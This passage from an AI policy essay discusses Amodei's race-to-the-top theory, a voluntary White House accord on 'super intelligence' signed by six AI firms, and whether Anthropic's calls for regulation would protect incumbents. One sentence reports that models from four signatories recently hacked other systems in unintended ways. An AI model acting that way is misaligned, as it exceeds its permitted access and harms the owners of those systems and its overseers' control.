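Amodei admits there is a tension in the theory. A company does more to improve other companies' practices when it leads, but a leader also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages a race to superintelligence along with the race to better practices, which is a bad trade-off for anyone who thinks those practices are still far from adequate.

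### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent evaluator, and have a board committee oversee it all.

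The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or standard testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work on standards. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* counts 308 words in the accord, finds no deadlines or penalties, and argues that every signatory was already doing what the accord asks.

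That last claim goes a little too far. Under the accord, companies should make sure their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways, and four of the signatories had failed to do so within the previous few months. But the accord does little to test whether a developer can afford safety, because the signatories accepted the same obligations on the same day and face no fine for ignoring them. It could still be a useful first step towards a common safety cost, because companies that meet regularly will more easily notice which of them isn't fulfilling its obligations.

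### Would binding rules protect the incumbents?

Critics say leading developers ask for regulation because rules would shut out their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) quotes the charge but disagrees, concluding that Anthropic's leaders aren't faking their worries.

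The suspicion has grown with the companies' commercial difficulties. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American models, and cheaper. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls to slow down "very suspicious", but thinks the companies have both real safety concerns and commercial anxiety. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted that a few days separated Anthropic's confidential filing for a stock market listing and its call for a slowdown.

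The proposed rules may matter more here than the motives behind them, and they differ a lot in whom they would hurt. Mandatory audits and licensed testing are fixed costs, which weigh much more heavily on small developers. A required wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research would instead burden the leaders. In the version Lifland quotes from Amodei's essay, the wait applies to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A follower whose model is no better than those already on sale presumably wouldn't have to wait, so it could catch up while the leaders waited. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A company that only wanted to keep its rivals out would be unlikely to ask for this.

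Anthropic asked for something different in private. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress and that leaked in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and only if the danger was imminent and threatened over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Critics said these included parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

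The draft's light rules for halting models weaken the accusation that Anthropic wants heavy regulation to crush small competitors. They fit better with a company that wants few obligations for itself. Amodei's November essay goes further than the draft, and he now opposes broad limits on state regulation, but he has not named a bill that contains the waiting period.
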